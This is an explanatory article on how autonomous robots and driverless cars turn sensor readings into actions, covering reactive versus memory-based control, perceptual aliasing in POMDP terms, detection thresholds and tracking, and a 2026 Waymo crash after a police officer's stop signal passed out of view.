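# Context-dependent failures of reactive and learned perception in autonomous robots

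## How robots turn sensor readings into actions

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its movements without a person steering it. Examples include driverless taxis and the low carts that carry shelves around warehouses. Every autonomous robot needs a procedure for turning sensor readings into motor commands. Designing this procedure is hard partly because the right movement often depends on facts that the readings do not contain.

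How an autonomous car should respond to a traffic cone depends on the cone's surroundings. If a single cone stands in the lane, the car should steer around it. If the cone is cargo on the back of a lorry, the car should ignore it and follow the lorry at the usual distance. If the cone is part of a row that closes the road, the car should not drive through a gap in the row, even if the car would fit. The cone itself looks much the same in all three camera images. Engineers use the term "observation" for what the sensors deliver at one moment. A feature's context is the set of circumstances outside it that determine what it means or what a robot should do about it.

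Context includes local custom. *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper from the Freie Universität Berlin, reports that German road crews rarely use cones at roadworks and typically keep them for temporary incidents. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* describes a 2021 video in which a Tesla's driver-assistance software repeatedly detected traffic lights on the highway ahead. The lights were real but were cargo on a truck. The software did not distinguish them from working signals, though the car does not seem to have braked hard for them.

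### Planning, reacting and the compromise

Artificial intelligence researchers built several early mobile robots around a design called sense-plan-act. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) names three: Shakey at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, the Cart at Stanford, and Hilare in Toulouse. Each robot sensed its surroundings and built a two- or three-dimensional model of them. A planner then worked out a path inside the model, and the robot followed it. The model was a simple world model, which is an internal record of the state of the world with a way of predicting how that state will change. "State" here means everything about the present world that affects what happens next, whether or not a sensor detects it.

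These robots were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers available and in surroundings that researchers had at least partly arranged for them. They spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model. They also handled change badly. For example, the Cart's estimate of its own position failed when shadows moved with the sun.

*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) traces the problem to the one-way flow of information from sensors to model to plan to wheels. Planning takes time, so the world may change before the plan is ready. When a step turned out differently than the planner expected, the robot carried out the remaining steps even though they no longer fit the circumstances, and researchers had to chase it to press its emergency stop.

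In 1986, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed an alternative called the subsumption architecture. It is the best-known form of reactive control, which computes actions from current observations with little or no stored state. Brooks's slogan was that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot that senses the world often enough does not need an internal copy of it. A subsumption robot has several layers, each of which links sensing to action by itself. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) explains how this worked in Allen, a robot that measured distances with sonar.

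Allen's lowest layer avoided obstacles. It treated each sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance. For echoes at distances dᵢ, in directions given by unit vectors uᵢ, the total push was proportional to −Σ uᵢ/dᵢ². If the total push was strong enough, the robot moved in the direction of the push. A separate reflex stopped the robot when it was moving forward and something was right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until someone approached, and then it scurried away.

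The next layer produced a random heading about every ten seconds and added the obstacle forces to it, which made Allen wander. A third layer made Allen look for distant places and head for them, using wheel rotations to check its progress.

Higher layers took control by blocking a lower layer's output (inhibition) or replacing a signal with their own (suppression). In the version Brooks described in 1990, either kind of override lasted two clock ticks, and on most of the robots a tick was 0.04 seconds. A higher layer therefore had to keep sending messages to keep control. If it stopped, the lower layer took over again in under a tenth of a second.

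Subsumption robots were fast and avoided collisions well. But they had almost no memory, so they depended entirely on their sensors, which can fail. For example, a smooth wall can deflect a sonar pulse so that no echo returns, and the robot then doesn't detect the wall. Gat points out that a robot might do well to remember that a wall was there a moment ago. Stored state can become outdated, but without it the robot has no record of objects its sensors miss.

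By the early 1990s at least three research groups had arrived, more or less independently, at the same compromise, the three-layer architecture. It sorts algorithms by the state they hold:

- The controller holds little or no state and links sensors directly to motors.
- The sequencer holds memories of the past and selects which behaviour the controller should run.
- The deliberator makes predictions about the future, which includes slow work such as planning a route.

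Gat's example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot with twelve sonars that competed in a 1993 contest. Its controller stopped the robot when an obstacle came close, slowed it for obstacles further off and let it speed up only gradually after a run of clear readings. If an obstacle stood directly ahead, the controller did not turn the robot, because the readings gave no reason to choose left or right. The sequencer made that choice. In the maze event, where robots had to fetch a coffeepot, the sequencer also recorded the turns Alfred made while following a wall. The deliberator compared this record with a stored map until only one location fitted, and then planned a path. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was nearby.

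### Inside a driverless car

A modern driverless car has far better sensors than Alfred and uses trained neural networks for most of its work, but it still must combine quick responses with memory and prediction. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in the United States, is a useful example because it has published an outline of its system.

The latest version of the computer in Waymo's cars processes images from 13 cameras at once, according to the company's *A look under our trunk* (2026). The cars also have radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar gives precise three-dimensional shape, cameras pick up colour and text (such as the colour of a traffic light or the words on a sign), and radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust.

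A learned detector, a trained network that finds and labels objects in sensor data, then turns these signals into a list of the objects present at one moment. A tracker links the objects in each list to those in the next, so that the car recognizes a cone in successive lists as the same cone. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple tracking rule to label recorded video. The rule treats two boxes drawn around objects in successive frames as the same object if their overlap exceeds 30% of the total area they cover together and a score for how similar the objects look exceeds 0.7. If the labels along a track disagree, the rule uses the majority label.

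Tracking an object across several images gives a robot some of the context that a single image lacks. For example, a traffic cone that moves down the highway at the same speed as a lorry is almost certainly being carried by it.

The car also carries a stored map. Waymo treats its map as another input alongside the sensors, which leaves more computing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. A map can also hold context about cones. The patent *Mapping active and inactive construction zones for autonomous driving* describes a car that records whether a construction zone is active and, if so, drives through it more cautiously. But stored context can go out of date within seconds. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) shows a sequence in which a road worker holds up a "STOP" sign, then changes it to "SLOW" as a truck passes. A car that recognised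 the worker but stored only the first sign would keep waiting after it was allowed to go.

A prediction module estimates where other road users will go, and a planner selects a path, or trajectory, for the car. Early driverless cars had a separate program for each of these jobs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes how Waymo now groups them into a few large networks. One network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects. A second, slower network handles unusual scenes using a vision-language model, which is trained on both images and text. In Waymo's example, the lanes beside a burning vehicle may be clear, but the sensible response is to take another route or turn around. A third network, the world decoder, uses the outputs of the other two to produce predictions and trajectories. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also lists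 the vehicle's own history among the decoder's inputs. A separate layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

Tesla and Wayve, a British start-up, describe their systems as a single network that handles the whole driving task, rather than as separate parts. Such a network is a learned policy, where a policy is any rule, written or learned, that maps observations (or a history of them) to actions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (2025) argues that both sides exaggerate the difference, since Waymo also trains its networks together and Wayve's diagram includes a separate safety subsystem. Separate parts have the clear advantage that engineers can test each one alone. If a car hits a cone, they can check whether the cone was on the list of objects.

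Gat's way of sorting algorithms still works on these cars. A detector that processes one image at a time holds no state. The tracker and the map store information about the past, and the prediction module and the planner look ahead. Together, the tracks, map and predictions form the car's world model. These categories don't depend on whether a part is learned. Allen was reactive and had no learned parts, while Waymo's world decoder is a trained network that produces predictions. So a driverless car that seems to ignore a cone's context is not necessarily purely reactive. Its world model may have included the context, and the planner may have failed to use it.

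### What a detector puts out

Each entry in a detector's list has a label and a box marking where the object is in the image. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a vision-language model for driving, shows the model's output for a roadwork scene. The output lists one work vehicle, four tubular markers (thin upright posts) and eight cones, each with four numbers for the corners of its box. The list does not record whether the cones close a lane or merely mark its edge.

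Conventional detectors also attach a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, to each box. A higher score means a stronger match between that part of the image and the label, though the score is not necessarily a reliable probability. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it.

Suppose a scene contains three cones and an orange bin. The detector gives the cones scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and labels the bin a cone with a score of 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the software reports two cones. The third cone is a missed detection, an object that is present but not reported. The detection rate, or the share of present objects that the software reports, is two out of three. With a threshold of 0.25, the software reports all three cones, but it also reports the bin as a cone, which is a false alarm.

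The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Ghosh and colleagues used a threshold of 25% when they searched video for images of work zones. This gave them a high detection rate and many false alarms, which was acceptable because people then sorted the results by hand. Nobody sorts the detections in a moving car, where a missed cone can lead to a collision and a false alarm can cause hard braking in front of other traffic. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector or more information.

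### Inside a warehouse robot

A warehouse robot has a simpler job. It moves more slowly, usually on a flat floor that its owner controls. Nav2, an open-source navigation package for mobile robots, has the typical parts. Its developers say more than 100 companies use it. The software estimates the robot's position and keeps a costmap, a grid that records which areas of the floor are blocked or risky to cross. A planner finds a route across the grid, and a controller turns the route into motor speeds. If the robot gets stuck, the software runs recovery routines to try to free it. The map, the costmap and the position estimate make up the world model.

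Many warehouse robots also have a safety scanner, a laser device that works separately from the navigation software. If something enters a set zone around the robot, the scanner slows or stops it. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* does a similar job in software. It uses sensor data directly, bypassing the costmap and the planner, so an error in either cannot prevent the stop. However, it runs on the robot's ordinary processor and does not replace a certified scanner.

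This protective layer is the most purely reactive part of either machine. It needs no trained network because it uses only laser distance measurements. These don't identify the object, so the layer responds the same way to a person's leg and a loose sheet of packing film. The owner adds learned perception by installing a camera and a detector to tell such things apart.

### Two different faults

Context can cause a robot to fail in two ways, which need different remedies.

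In an interpretation fault, the reading is correct but the robot acts on the wrong meaning. For example, the detector correctly labels a cone on a lorry, and the car brakes for it anyway. Computer scientists at UC Irvine (2022) produced a similar effect on a campus test course, where cones, boxes, bicycles and bins at the roadside could make a driverless vehicle stop abruptly. Jiang and colleagues found the fault in much newer vision-language models, which could detect cones and barriers in work zones but still proposed paths far from the one the human driver had taken. The researchers then trained a model on written explanations of why drivers acted as they did, which reduced its average distance from the driver's path by 9% compared with training on the paths alone. The gain is modest, and the measure is imperfect because a path that differs from the driver's may also be safe.

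In a recognition fault, the reading itself is wrong because the context is unusual. For example, a detector may miss a cone in plain view because it is lying on its side in snow or is in front of a pile of orange netting. Ghosh and colleagues tested detectors on work zones, which are rare in ordinary training data, using average precision, a score that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms across all thresholds. Two general-purpose detectors scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 on work-zone objects, while a detector trained on the researchers' own images scored about 30. Newer models probably do better, judging by the results Jiang and colleagues report. The scores also do not separate errors on unfamiliar objects from errors on familiar objects in unfamiliar places, and only the latter are strictly faults of context.

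A car that drives into a closed lane may have missed the traffic cones (a recognition fault), or it may have detected all of them and treated the gap between two as a way through (an interpretation fault). The two faults can be hard to tell apart from outside the car. A better planner will not fix a recognition fault, because the planner never receives the missed cones, and a better detector will not fix an interpretation fault, because the detector was already right.

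## Why the same sensor reading can call for different actions

Suppose a robot has to get from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it may end up in either of two hallways that look identical to its sensors but call for different movements. A rule that gives one fixed movement for "hallway" works in one and fails in the other. Kaelbling (1996), in *State-Free Deterministic Policies*, points out that a robot with such a rule takes an infinite number of steps on average, because it always has some chance of entering the wrong hallway and never getting out.

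Two states that need different actions can produce the same observation, a problem called perceptual aliasing. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) used the term more broadly, for any case where one internal reading could stand for several states of the world or one state could produce several readings. In its simulation, a robot arm registered the features of only two blocks at a time, so two piles that differed elsewhere looked the same. The paper noted that this can be "a blessing or a curse". A robot that only has to pick up a green block is better off ignoring most of the other blocks, but ignoring details is harmful when they change what the robot should do. *UniMem* (2026), a paper on robot arms, uses the term only for this harmful case, where near-identical observations require different actions depending on what happened earlier in the task.

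### The problem in symbols

Researchers usually model the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world
- A, the set of actions
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
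- r(s, a), the average reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the set of possible observations
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the robot receives the observation o but never the state s.

The robot aims to maximise its return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of its rewards. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It can also represent the probability that the run continues after each step, so γ = 0.9 means a 10% chance of the run ending at every step.

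A purely reactive, or memoryless, policy assigns an action based on the current observation alone, written a = π(o). If two states produce the same observation, the policy assigns the same action to both, even if their best actions differ.

### What a fixed rule can cost

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much reward an agent can lose when different states look the same. Its example has two states, one observation and two actions, and can be pictured as a cart in a short corridor with identical-looking ends. At the left end, driving right gives a reward of R and takes the cart to the right end. Driving left gives a reward of −R, and the cart hits the wall and stays there. At the right end, the rewards for the two actions are swapped.

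Take R = 1 and γ = 0.9. A cart that can tell the two ends apart earns 1 at every step, so its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A memoryless cart with a fixed rule has only one observation to act on, so it must always drive left or always drive right. Suppose it always drives right. If it starts at the left end, it earns 1 on the first step and then bumps the right-hand wall forever, losing 1 each time. Those losses add up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the return is 1 − 9 = −8. No fixed rule can do better, and even this return depends on where the cart starts. If it starts at the right end, it loses 1 at every step and its return is −10.

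Choosing a direction by coin toss at each step does better. The cart then has an even chance of choosing the right direction at either end, so its average payoff at every step is 0, and its expected return is also 0.

Alternating between left and right does better still. If the first move is wrong, the cart loses 1 and stays put, but every move after that is correct. The return is −1 + 9 = 8, or 10 if the first move is correct. The cart never identifies which end it is at, but it must store its last move, so this policy is no longer memoryless.

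The gap in return between acting with full knowledge of the state and following the best fixed rule is 2γR/(1 − γ), or 18 with these numbers. This gap grows without limit as R grows, but the best possible return grows in the same proportion. The more important result is that the best fixed rule scores −8 on a scale from −10 to 10. Singh and colleagues showed that confusing just two states can turn a nearly perfect result into nearly the worst possible one. Performance is therefore not guaranteed to decline gently as sensors hide more of the state, though some researchers had hoped it would.

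Aliasing can also stop a robot from learning a good rule when one exists. Whitehead and Ballard describe a row of eight squares with a reward of 5,000 in the last one. Moving right is correct everywhere, but the third and sixth squares look the same. They tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward from each observation and steers towards higher estimates. With a discount of 0.8, the third square is worth 2,048 and the sixth 4,000. The method gives both squares a single estimate between these values, which makes the third square look better than the fifth. A robot in the fourth square therefore learns to turn back. Once it does, it rarely reaches the sixth square, so the shared estimate falls and the robot starts moving right again, and the policy never settles.

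Their remedy was to let the robot look around. It took four extra looks after each move, and a modified learning method lowered the value of any view whose predicted reward had been too high. This works only if at least one view distinguishes the states, and sometimes none does. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling describe a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot sense whether it is loaded. Halfway along, it should head for the unloading point if it is full and the loading point if it is empty. Looking around does not help, but a single bit of memory does. The cart sets the bit at one end, clears it at the other, and uses it to choose a direction. If the bit counts as part of the observation, a memoryless rule is good enough again.

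### When memoryless rules do well

The two-state corridor is a deliberate worst case. Many real tasks are easier, and a memoryless policy takes little computation to run, so it is worth asking how good the best one is. Finding it can be hard, however. The computer scientist Michael Littman proved in 1994 that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of observations. With four actions and 30 observations, there are 4³⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁸.

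*Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy* (Loch and Singh, 1998) showed that an ordinary learning method can often find a very good rule anyway. The method, Sarsa(λ), gives credit for a reward to the whole run of recent actions, not just the last one. Loch and Singh tested it on simulated problems published by other researchers. In one, a robot had to cross a grid with obstacles and could see only the eight squares around it, which gave the 30 observations above. Over all 46 starting squares, the learned rule took a total of 416 steps to reach the goal, compared with the 404 that a robot would have needed if it always knew its exact position.

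In a simulated office where the robot's observations were correct only 70% of the time, the memoryless rule reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 58.6% for the best of the earlier methods that used memory. A well-chosen simple rule can therefore beat a poor use of memory. Memory may still have been useful in the office, because the earlier methods used rough approximations to avoid the heavy computing an exact solution required. The most successful of them also had a shorter median route, at 51 steps compared with 73 for the memoryless rule.

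In another of Loch and Singh's problems, a robot in a small grid could sense only whether there was a wall immediately to its left or right, so three of the squares looked the same. Moving east from one of them was dangerous because it was next to a square with a penalty, so the best memoryless rule was to go north in all three. In the top left corner, this made the robot bump into the wall repeatedly until a random slip carried it east. Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 possible memoryless rules and confirmed that none did better. The average reward was 0.024 per step, compared with about 0.11 for a method that used memory. When they let the policy use the previous observation as well as the current one, the average rose to 0.1124. Adding a third observation brought no further gain.

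Tasks differ in how much of the past a robot must remember. One extra observation was enough for the small grid, and one bit for the cart. *RMBench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, starts from the premise that the missing information usually lies in a few moments scattered through the task, rather than in the last few images. A robot that keeps only a short run of recent images will lose that information.

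### Turning a history into a belief

The POMDP model offers a systematic way to use everything the robot has observed without storing it all. The robot keeps a belief, b(s), which is the probability it assigns to each state. After each action and observation it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum predicts where the action has probably taken the robot. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. The denominator is the overall probability of that observation, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

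Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row. The goal is the third square, which the robot recognises on arrival. The other three look identical. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot in the opposite direction. If the robot runs into the end of the row, it stays where it is. At the start it is equally likely to be in any of the three identical squares, so its belief is [0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333].

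The robot now tries to move east and does not see the goal. Before it takes that observation into account, its probabilities are:

- Square 1: 0.1 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.067 (a failed move from square 1 or square 2)
- Square 2: 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300 (a successful move from square 1)
- Square 3: 0.9 × 0.333 + 0.1 × 0.333 = 0.333 (a successful move from square 2 or a failed one from square 4)
- Square 4: 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300 (a move into the end of the row)

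Since the robot did not see the goal, it cannot be in square 3. It sets that square's probability to zero and divides the others by their total, 0.667. The new belief is [0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450]. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes [0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736].

Every observation so far has been the same, but the robot now has good reason to turn round because it is probably stuck at the east end. A memoryless robot that always goes east would keep pushing against the end of the row until a failed move happened to carry it back to the goal, which would take ten tries on average.

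If the robot calculates its belief correctly, the rest of its history adds no information about its present state. But the calculation needs correct values for T and O. If the corridor has changed since someone measured it, the robot can become steadily more confident of the wrong position. The full calculation also takes a lot of computation when there are many states, so engineers often use a simplified version. A common one, the Kalman filter, keeps a single best estimate of the robot's position with a region of uncertainty around it. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this would not suit a robot that is almost sure it is in the northeast corner of a building but doesn't know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

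### Evidence from machines

Engineers ran into perceptual aliasing before most of this theory was in place. In 1991 Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone reported on their attempt to control a simulated aircraft with the subsumption architecture. Brooks had proposed that one layer of such a controller should change something in the world and another should sense the change and respond, so that the layers could avoid sending each other messages. Hartley and Pipitone found that this rarely helped. In a passage that Gat quotes, they explained that two nearly identical situations could have different meanings because the context differed. For example, a steady loss of height near the ground is correct when an aircraft is landing but an emergency at most other times, so a layer that senses only the loss of height cannot select the right response.

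They also complained that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change to the vehicle could force a redesign of the whole controller. Their difficulties therefore can't be attributed to missing context alone.

The sonar problem from the previous section is a clearer case. A missing echo can mean either open floor or a smooth wall, and a robot that remembers the wall can tell which. To limit the damage from wrong memories, Gat recommended that any state stored in the controller expire after a fixed time, but this also discards correct memories.

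Current robots still have this problem. Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *ActiveArena* (2026) compares π0.5, a model without memory, with MemER, a model that has memory. In one task the robot had to arrange blocks of different sizes. MemER placed the medium block and went to look for the small one, while π0.5 kept returning to the medium block and moving it. In another task the robot had to inspect the colour on the back of an object, turn the object round, and put it in the matching area. π0.5 kept going back to inspect the object and never placed it.

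*MemoryVAM* (2026) reports a similar result from physical robots, in tasks such as picking up a toy a set number of times. A policy with memory succeeded in 78.0% of attempts on average. A memoryless policy's success rate collapsed when the robot could not see how much of the task it had done. Memoryless policies sometimes completed single-step versions of the tasks, as the theory predicts.

These researchers chose tasks that need memory, so their results do not indicate how common aliasing is in everyday work. The same applies to *IntentVLA* (2026), which measured aliasing directly. It took moments from the ambiguous parts of its test tasks and searched for other moments that looked most similar. On average, 49.7% of these lookalikes called for a different next step. A second image-recognition model gave 51.3%, so the result does not seem specific to one network.

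Adding memory does not guarantee that a policy will use it well. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) proposes a test that uses two histories ending in exactly the same scene but calling for different actions. For example, an object may have started on a different mat in each history, with both mats now empty. The test gives the policy each memory in turn, keeps the scene unchanged, and checks whether the policy's action fits that history. The action can change with the memory and still be wrong, and the researchers also saw this on a physical two-armed robot. A higher score after adding memory is therefore weak evidence that the memory supplied the missing context.

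### Brooks's case against stored models

There is much evidence in favour of memory, but Brooks had good reasons to build robots with so little of it. As the slow planning robots had shown, a stored model begins to go out of date as soon as the robot makes it, whereas the world itself is always current and contains every detail.

One example is Herbert, a robot that wandered around offices and collected empty drink cans from desks. Its can-finding system lined the robot up with a can but sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and started the arm reaching when they stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. As a result, Herbert would take a can that a person put in its hand, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

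Genghis, a six-legged robot, walked over rough ground with no central record of where its legs were. Each motor responded to signals from force sensors and a few other parts. Walking suits this approach well because the current force on a leg largely determines what the leg should do next.

Herbert also shows the weakness of the approach, because stopped wheels are a good sign that there is a can to pick up only if the robot rarely stops for any other reason. Gat found no record that Herbert ever completed the whole task without a mistake, though he blamed this mainly on the difficulty of managing a complex subsumption program.

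Brooks's robots were not strictly memoryless. Squirt, which weighed about 50 grams, hid in dark corners, waited for a noise followed by a few minutes of silence, and then moved towards where the noise had been, which required it to store the direction. Toto built a map of its surroundings, spread across many small programs. When researchers added expectations based on where Toto had just been, it could recover after getting lost. Brooks objected to a central, symbolic model of the world that every action depended on. POMDP theory does not require such a model, and the belief update can be a simple calculation over a few numbers.

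### Kirsh's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh accepted much of this. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) called behaviour "situation-determined" if a creature can control it by perception alone, and argued that more behaviour fits this description than people assume. One of his examples is a jigsaw puzzle. The player may have to look for a long time, but can tell whether a piece fits from the pieces and the unfinished picture. A correct placement never makes a later one impossible, so the player does not need to plan ahead.

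Other activities do not work like this. Kirsh listed several kinds that depend on reasoning or memory, including:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour you have to predict
- preparing for events beyond the range of your senses
- following advice or a recipe that someone else has written from a different point of view
- solving problems, such as working out how much paper you need to wrap a parcel

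A robot making tea for guests can pour and stir almost purely by reacting to its current sensor readings, but the number of cups it should make depends on how many people are in the next room.

Kirsh concluded that an intelligent robot would need concepts, meaning the ability to recognise what different situations have in common and to reason about it when it is not in view. A child who knows what a dog is will avoid hitting one because it would hurt, even though nothing in the dog's appearance shows this. He also pointed out that the same failure can need different repairs in different situations. A robot that sees only the failure therefore lacks the information to choose a repair, which is the problem known as perceptual aliasing.

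Kirsh's argument supports memory and prediction more firmly than it supports concepts. The cart with its single bit of memory does its job without any concept of a load. The case for concepts rests on harder tasks, such as taking advice, where a robot has to apply old knowledge in a new setting. A later theorem, that agents able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of their world, gives this case some support. Brooks believed that searching an organised memory was too slow for most actions, and Kirsh admitted that nobody could settle this without knowing how long the search takes in a particular creature or machine.

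### When the current observation is enough

Reactive control is enough when, for every observation, some action is acceptable in all the states that could have produced it. The robot then does not need to know which of those states it is in. For example, a warehouse robot can safely stop for anything its safety scanner detects, because stopping only causes a delay. The same response is harder to justify in a car on a motorway, where an unnecessary stop can cause a crash.

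Kirsh uses the example of a jigsaw to add another condition, that an action that looks harmless now must not lead the robot somewhere it cannot get out of, such as the wrong hallway on the way to the printer.

If a task fails this test, engineers can add a sensor, such as a scale that shows whether the cart is loaded, or let the robot look again from another angle. They can also change the surroundings, for instance by putting a sign in each hallway. But if the right action depends on something that happened earlier, the robot has to store that information. For example, a robotaxi must keep obeying a police officer's signal after the officer has turned away, even though nothing in view shows that the officer gave one.

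A robot's reliability depends on where it works as well as on its design. A rule that makes the robot turn left in every hallway can be reliable in a building with one hallway, but it stops being reliable if the owner adds a second hallway that looks the same and requires a right turn.

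## What happens when a robot loses sight of something that still matters

When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, a driverless car's cameras and lidar can no longer detect her, but she may still be about to cross the road. A purely reactive car would carry on as if she were gone. A tracker can keep a record of her while she is out of sight, but this helps only if the record lasts long enough and the planner uses it.

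### How a tracker works

A tracker keeps a track for each object, which is a running estimate of the object's position and velocity and of how uncertain both are. A detector might deliver a new list of objects ten times a second. Each time, a typical tracker goes through four steps:

1. It predicts where each object should be by now, often by assuming that the object has kept moving at the same velocity.
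2. It matches the new detections to the predictions, usually by choosing the pairs with the smallest total distance between them. It rejects any pair that is too far apart to be the same object.
3. It updates each matched track with the new detection.
4. It starts a track for each detection left over, and deletes any track that has gone without a match for too long.

Suppose a pedestrian was 4.00 metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the tracker predicts a distance of 3.85 metres, but the detector reports 3.75 metres. A tracker that uses a Kalman filter combines the two figures:

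new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

The weight K is P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction (a measure of its uncertainty) and R is the variance of the detection. If P and R are equal, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 3.80 metres.

When no detection matches, the tracker keeps the predicted position and increases P, its estimate of the uncertainty. If the pedestrian's speed is uncertain by 0.5 metres per second either way, two seconds out of sight add a metre of uncertainty to her position, and ten seconds add five metres.

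The tracker also needs a series of positions to work out velocity, because a single camera image or lidar scan usually shows where an object is but not how fast it is moving sideways. If the software discards a track, it loses the velocity estimate too.

### When to delete a track

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph) when a pedestrian 25 metres ahead walks behind a van. If she keeps going, she will step into the car's path two seconds later. The car brakes gently for as long as its tracker keeps her track, slowing by 2.5 metres per second every second. The outcome depends on how long the tracker keeps the track while she is out of sight and on what she does behind the van.

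| Time until deletion | She steps out after two seconds | She goes into a shop instead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | The car hits her | The car loses almost no time |
| 3 seconds | The car stops 5 metres short | The car slows down, then speeds up again |
| 20 seconds | The car stops 5 metres short | The car stops and waits 16 seconds for nobody |

With the shortest time, the car is moving at about 10 metres per second when she reappears 5 metres away. Braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, it would need 10²/(2 × 8) = 6.25 metres to stop. With the longest time, the car also brakes for false alarms. If the detector briefly mistakes a reflection for a person, the track can last for 20 seconds after the reflection disappears.

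The three-second limit works well here only because the van is short. A pedestrian could spend five seconds behind a long lorry, and the tracker would delete her before she came out.

A better rule takes account of why an object is missing from the list. Let p be the probability that the pedestrian is still where the track puts her, and let D be the detection rate for a person in that position. If the detector does not report her, Bayes' rule gives a new probability:

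p′ = p(1 − D) / (1 − pD)

If she should be in plain view, D might be 0.9. One miss cuts p from 0.9 to 0.47, and a second cuts it to 0.08, so the tracker can delete her track almost at once. If a van is in the way, D is close to zero and a miss leaves p almost unchanged. The tracker should lower p only gradually, to allow for the chance that she has turned back. To apply this rule, the car must work out which areas its sensors can see at each moment.

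The formula also assumes that each miss is independent of the last. If a detector misses a fallen cone because of the snow around it, it will probably miss the cone in the next image for the same reason. The tracker would count every miss as new evidence, and p would soon fall close to zero while the cone was still in the lane.

### The officer behind the traffic

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car came to an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

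This account comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an AutoSpies news item based on Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, also describes the car following an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

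Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo report that probably concerns the same collision, although the public copy omits the day. It describes a crash at 8 mph in Austin, Texas. An officer had directed the other car into the intersection. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the cars' front corners collided. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars were towed. The report records that the Waymo was inside its operating domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and speeds for which its system is approved. It does not mention a signal to stop or a blocked view, so on its own it reads like an account of an ordinary failure to give way.

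Waymo filed recall 26E087 on 19 November for a safety defect that it had corrected with a software update. It began sending out the update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recall appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

### Why a car must store an order

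A traffic light shows its colour for as long as the colour applies, whereas an officer's signal to stop may last only a second but applies until the officer replaces or withdraws it. If the car cannot see an officer, a clear intersection can look the same whether an officer told the car to wait three seconds ago or nobody did. This is perceptual aliasing, as with the two identical hallways in the previous section, and a better camera would not resolve it.

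To store an order to stop, the car has to record whom the order was for, which movement it forbade, and what would end it. A wave from the same officer would end it, but a gap in traffic would not, because the officer may be holding the car back for a reason that isn't visible from the driver's seat. In the May crash, the officers were sending another vehicle through, so their signals were evidence about traffic that the Waymo could not see. The car lost that evidence when it stopped acting on the order.

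The car could also have allowed for the hidden vehicle without an officer's order, by treating any area its sensors could not see as possibly occupied, as a cautious planner would. But a car that waits for every hidden area to become visible would hardly move in a city, so an officer who can see more of the junction helps.

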